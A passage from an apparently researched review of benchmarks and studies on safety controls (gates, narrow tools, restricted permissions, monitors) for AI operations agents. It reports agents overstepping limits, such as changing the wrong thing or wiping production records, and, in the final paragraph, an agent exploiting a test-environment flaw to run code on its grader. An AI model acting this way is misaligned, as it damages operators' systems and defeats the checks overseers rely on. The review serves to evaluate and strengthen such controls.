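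Real incidents also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, so that around six were active at once. For each fault, an agent earned equal credit for linking it to the right alerts, finding the cause and repairing it. Attempting a forbidden action would have halved the agent's score for the whole run, but no agent attempted one.

The best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark removed them. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second. With one of the two models, four methods left users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than doing nothing would have. Both models were inexpensive, and few teams face 60 faults in an hour, so this is weak evidence about how the best models would perform on an ordinary day.

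There are three other 2026 benchmarks: SREGym tests repairs one fault at a time, DBA-Bench tests database repairs, and ITBench-AA tests whether agents can identify the component that caused a recorded fault. Tian and colleagues cite the SREGym scores below, and *Incident-Arena* cites the scores for the other two.

| Benchmark | Date | Best result | Checks for damage elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
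| SREGym | May 2026 | 72.6% of diagnoses, 78.5% of repairs | No |
| DBA-Bench | July 2026 | 17.9% safe repairs, against 93.4% for human experts | Yes |
| SRE-Marathon | September 2026 | 41.3 out of 100 | Yes |
| Incident-Arena | October 2026 | 64.3% | Yes |
| ITBench-AA | 2026 | Below 50% | Not applicable |

The scores measure different things, so they don't rank the models. They do suggest that agents look better when a benchmark ignores side effects.

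*Incident-Arena* compares 13 benchmarks, including itself. Only two fully check whether a repair went too far or damaged something else, and only two recheck the repair after a wait or a restart. The comparison does not cover human intervention. *SRE-Marathon* includes rollback as one way to repair a fault, but its score does not measure whether an agent can undo its own failed change. Bilal and colleagues want evaluations to score both recovery and human intervention, since an agent that succeeds only after an engineer steps in three times saves little work.

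### Tests with and without the controls

Determining whether a control helped requires comparing results with and without it. A benchmark score cannot provide that comparison, because every agent in the test usually works under the same controls.

**Grounding.** *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called OperAID, in which an agent had to repair faults in the core of a 5G network. Giving the agent read-only tools for observing the system raised its success rate from 11% to 61%. The effect is large, but OperAID has only three tasks.

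Evidence traces seem to help people more than they help the agent. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports that one system completed just as many tasks after its traces were removed, but it no longer kept the record that an investigator would need after a failure. A team that judges traces by success rate alone might therefore drop them as useless.

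**Gates.** Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what agents do when nothing stops them. They gave five combinations of agent and model 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, with confirmation prompts switched off. Depending on the combination, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs. (The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which an agent acted.)

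When agents acted on a request that named its exact target, they succeeded safely 67.9% of the time, but this fell to 8.6% for the vaguest requests. They acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Most of the models were small, so newer ones may be more careful. Still, the result supports having the gate, rather than the agent, work out how far a change could spread.

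*Ghost in the Context* (2026) ran the same proposed actions with and without a fixed guard. The guard blocked the violations its rules could express, even though the model kept proposing unsafe actions.

A gate can also make an agent more reliable. *NOMOS* (2026) tested one on simulated customer service, measuring the share of tasks the agent solved in all five of five attempts, divided by the share it solved in a single attempt. For airline requests, this ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.67. When the gate blocked a forbidden cancellation, the agent could try something else instead of leaving the booking records wrong. For retail requests, the ratio fell slightly, apparently because of the order in which the agent made its changes.

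Gates can block correct changes or let bad ones through, and both errors seem manageable in small tests. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counted correct changes that a gate wrongly blocked, and found one in 55 on an older set of airline tasks. The benchmark was at fault in that case, because its reference answer broke the airline's policy. Missing rules are the bigger problem. *Nidus* (2026) describes a system that checks changes to engineering documents. To test it, the developers removed 49 elements one at a time. The checks took less than half a second but caught only 32 of the removals. Five of the misses were connections between components that no rule protected, and the developers then added a rule for them.

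**Narrow tools.** Bracciale and colleagues had an agent add two sites to a customer's network, move two and remove one, using different interfaces to the same emulated network. With a raw command shell, the agent failed in all six attempts, running out of its 40 allowed steps each time. With an interface that accepted only structured requests, checked the result and undid failed changes, it succeeded in all six, using three steps and about a ninth as much text as with the shell. A higher step limit might have narrowed the difference.

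The narrow interface improved reliability, but the study could not show that it improved safety, because no agent damaged another customer's service in any of the 88 runs, with or without a list of forbidden commands. The network kept customers separate, which would have contained most mistakes. The experiment also does not show which part of the interface helped, and somebody had to build and check the interface before it could save the agent any steps.

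**Restricted permissions.** The best test of whether restrictions prevent harm is still Wang and colleagues' replication of the Replit incident. Its agents wiped production records only in the runs with a shared database. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder agents' work. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of the machine and then with limited network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights.

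Under the restrictions, the agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5, whose success rate fell the least, had the largest increase in cost. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the restrictions, and nobody had told the agents what the restrictions were. An operations team could reduce the loss in success by describing the limits to the agent and providing a tool for each permitted change. The study did not measure how much harm the restrictions would have prevented.

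**Changing suppliers.** Davidovich and colleagues tested two models in each other's software. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the unrestricted tasks in OpenAI's Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build, while Grok 4.5 solved 82.0% in Grok Build and 76.8% in Codex. These were coding tasks, but they show that a model that connects without trouble may still do the job much worse. This is good evidence for testing a replacement in advance, but only indirect evidence that open standards make it easier to leave a supplier. No study here tests whether a company with an exit plan recovers faster than one without.

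### Production reports

Several companies have published figures from live use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists these:

| System | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| XiHe | 12 months | Helped with over 3,000 incidents; found causes 25.8% faster |
| KRCA | 6 months | Cut diagnosis time by 77.3% |
| DualLane | Over a year | 7.1% agent-induced errors |

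The review points out that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently repeated the results. Most of the figures measure speed, so they are reasonable evidence that agents with access to live data help engineers find faults, but not that approvals, gates or audit trails prevent damage. DualLane's error rate is the closest to evidence of prevention, but the errors may not have harmed anyone, and there is no comparison with the same agent under weaker controls.

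Anthropic's monitor provides a much larger sample, with over a billion checks in a month, but the company did not report how many of the blocked actions would have done harm.

A proper comparison would need a great many changes, because serious harm is rare. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an outage ($p_1 = 0.001$) and a gate halves that rate ($p_2 = 0.0005$). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of changes needed in each group is roughly

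$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 47{,}000.$$

An agent that makes 180 changes a day would take almost a year and a half to complete both groups, and half of its changes would have to skip the gate. Few companies would agree to that. An easier method is to replay the blocked changes in a test copy of the system and count how many cause damage, but this only works if the copy behaves like the real system.

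### How much support does each principle have?

The strongest evidence comes from older engineering. Bilal and colleagues describe Batfish, which works out what a proposed network configuration would do before anyone deploys it, and VeriFlow, which blocks unsafe rules before they reach network devices. Both work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the change. Least privilege, staged releases and protected logs also have a long history.

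| Principle | Older systems | Tests with agents | Preventing harm in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current evidence that people can inspect | Strong | Moderate: live data improves repairs, and traces help investigators | Faster diagnosis only |
| Suggestions separate from actions | Strong | Moderate: gates enforce the rules they contain | Incident reports only |
| Existing identity and audit controls | Strong | Moderate for restricted access; little on delegated authority | Incident reports only |
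| No dependence on one vendor | Moderate | Weak: tests show mainly that switching can be costly | Cases of lost access only |

The ratings are judgements, and the "moderate" ones depend on combining small studies from different settings. Incident reports show that a missing control can contribute to a loss, but they don't show how often the same control fails when it is in place.

The strong ratings for older systems also don't fully apply to agents. A control that worked for scripts may fail with agents if it depends on nothing trying to get around it.

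### Do better models need the controls less?

Better models make fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of its *Incident-Arena* runs, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5. In Wang and colleagues' replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm less often than the other five models. The best argument for relaxing the controls is that, if this continues, a person who approves routine changes will prevent less and less harm while causing the same delay.

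Progress in reliability is uneven, though. GPT-6 Sol passed only 39% of its *Incident-Arena* runs, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving models more time to reason raised the average pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost per run. *MatOS* (2026) cites research by Rabanser and colleagues, who found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, measured by properties such as consistency and predictability. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the combination with the most safe successes also overstepped most often, because it acted more and asked less.

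An agent that makes fewer mistakes per action can also make just as many overall if it takes more actions. In the earlier example, an agent made 60 proposals a shift, and about one harmful change got past the reviewer every three shifts. Now suppose a new model is ten times safer, but the reviewer grows careless and catches only 13.6% of harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did. At 60 proposals a shift, about one harmful change gets through every ten shifts, so the company is still better off. But if the company trusts the new model with 600 proposals a shift, about one gets through every shift.

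Rare errors are also harder to study. To be fairly sure of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a team would need about 3,000 different test runs, and the supplier may release another model before the team finishes them.

An agent's capability affects some controls more than others. Gates, backups and narrow permissions add little work per action, and they limit the damage from mistakes even when mistakes are rare. But a more capable agent is better at finding gaps in them. In an early version of *Incident-Arena*, an agent exploited a flaw in the test environment and ran its own code on the machine that graded it. As models improve, operators will probably have less reason to require approval for routine, reversible changes, and more reason to check that the remaining limits can stop an agent that tries to get past them.
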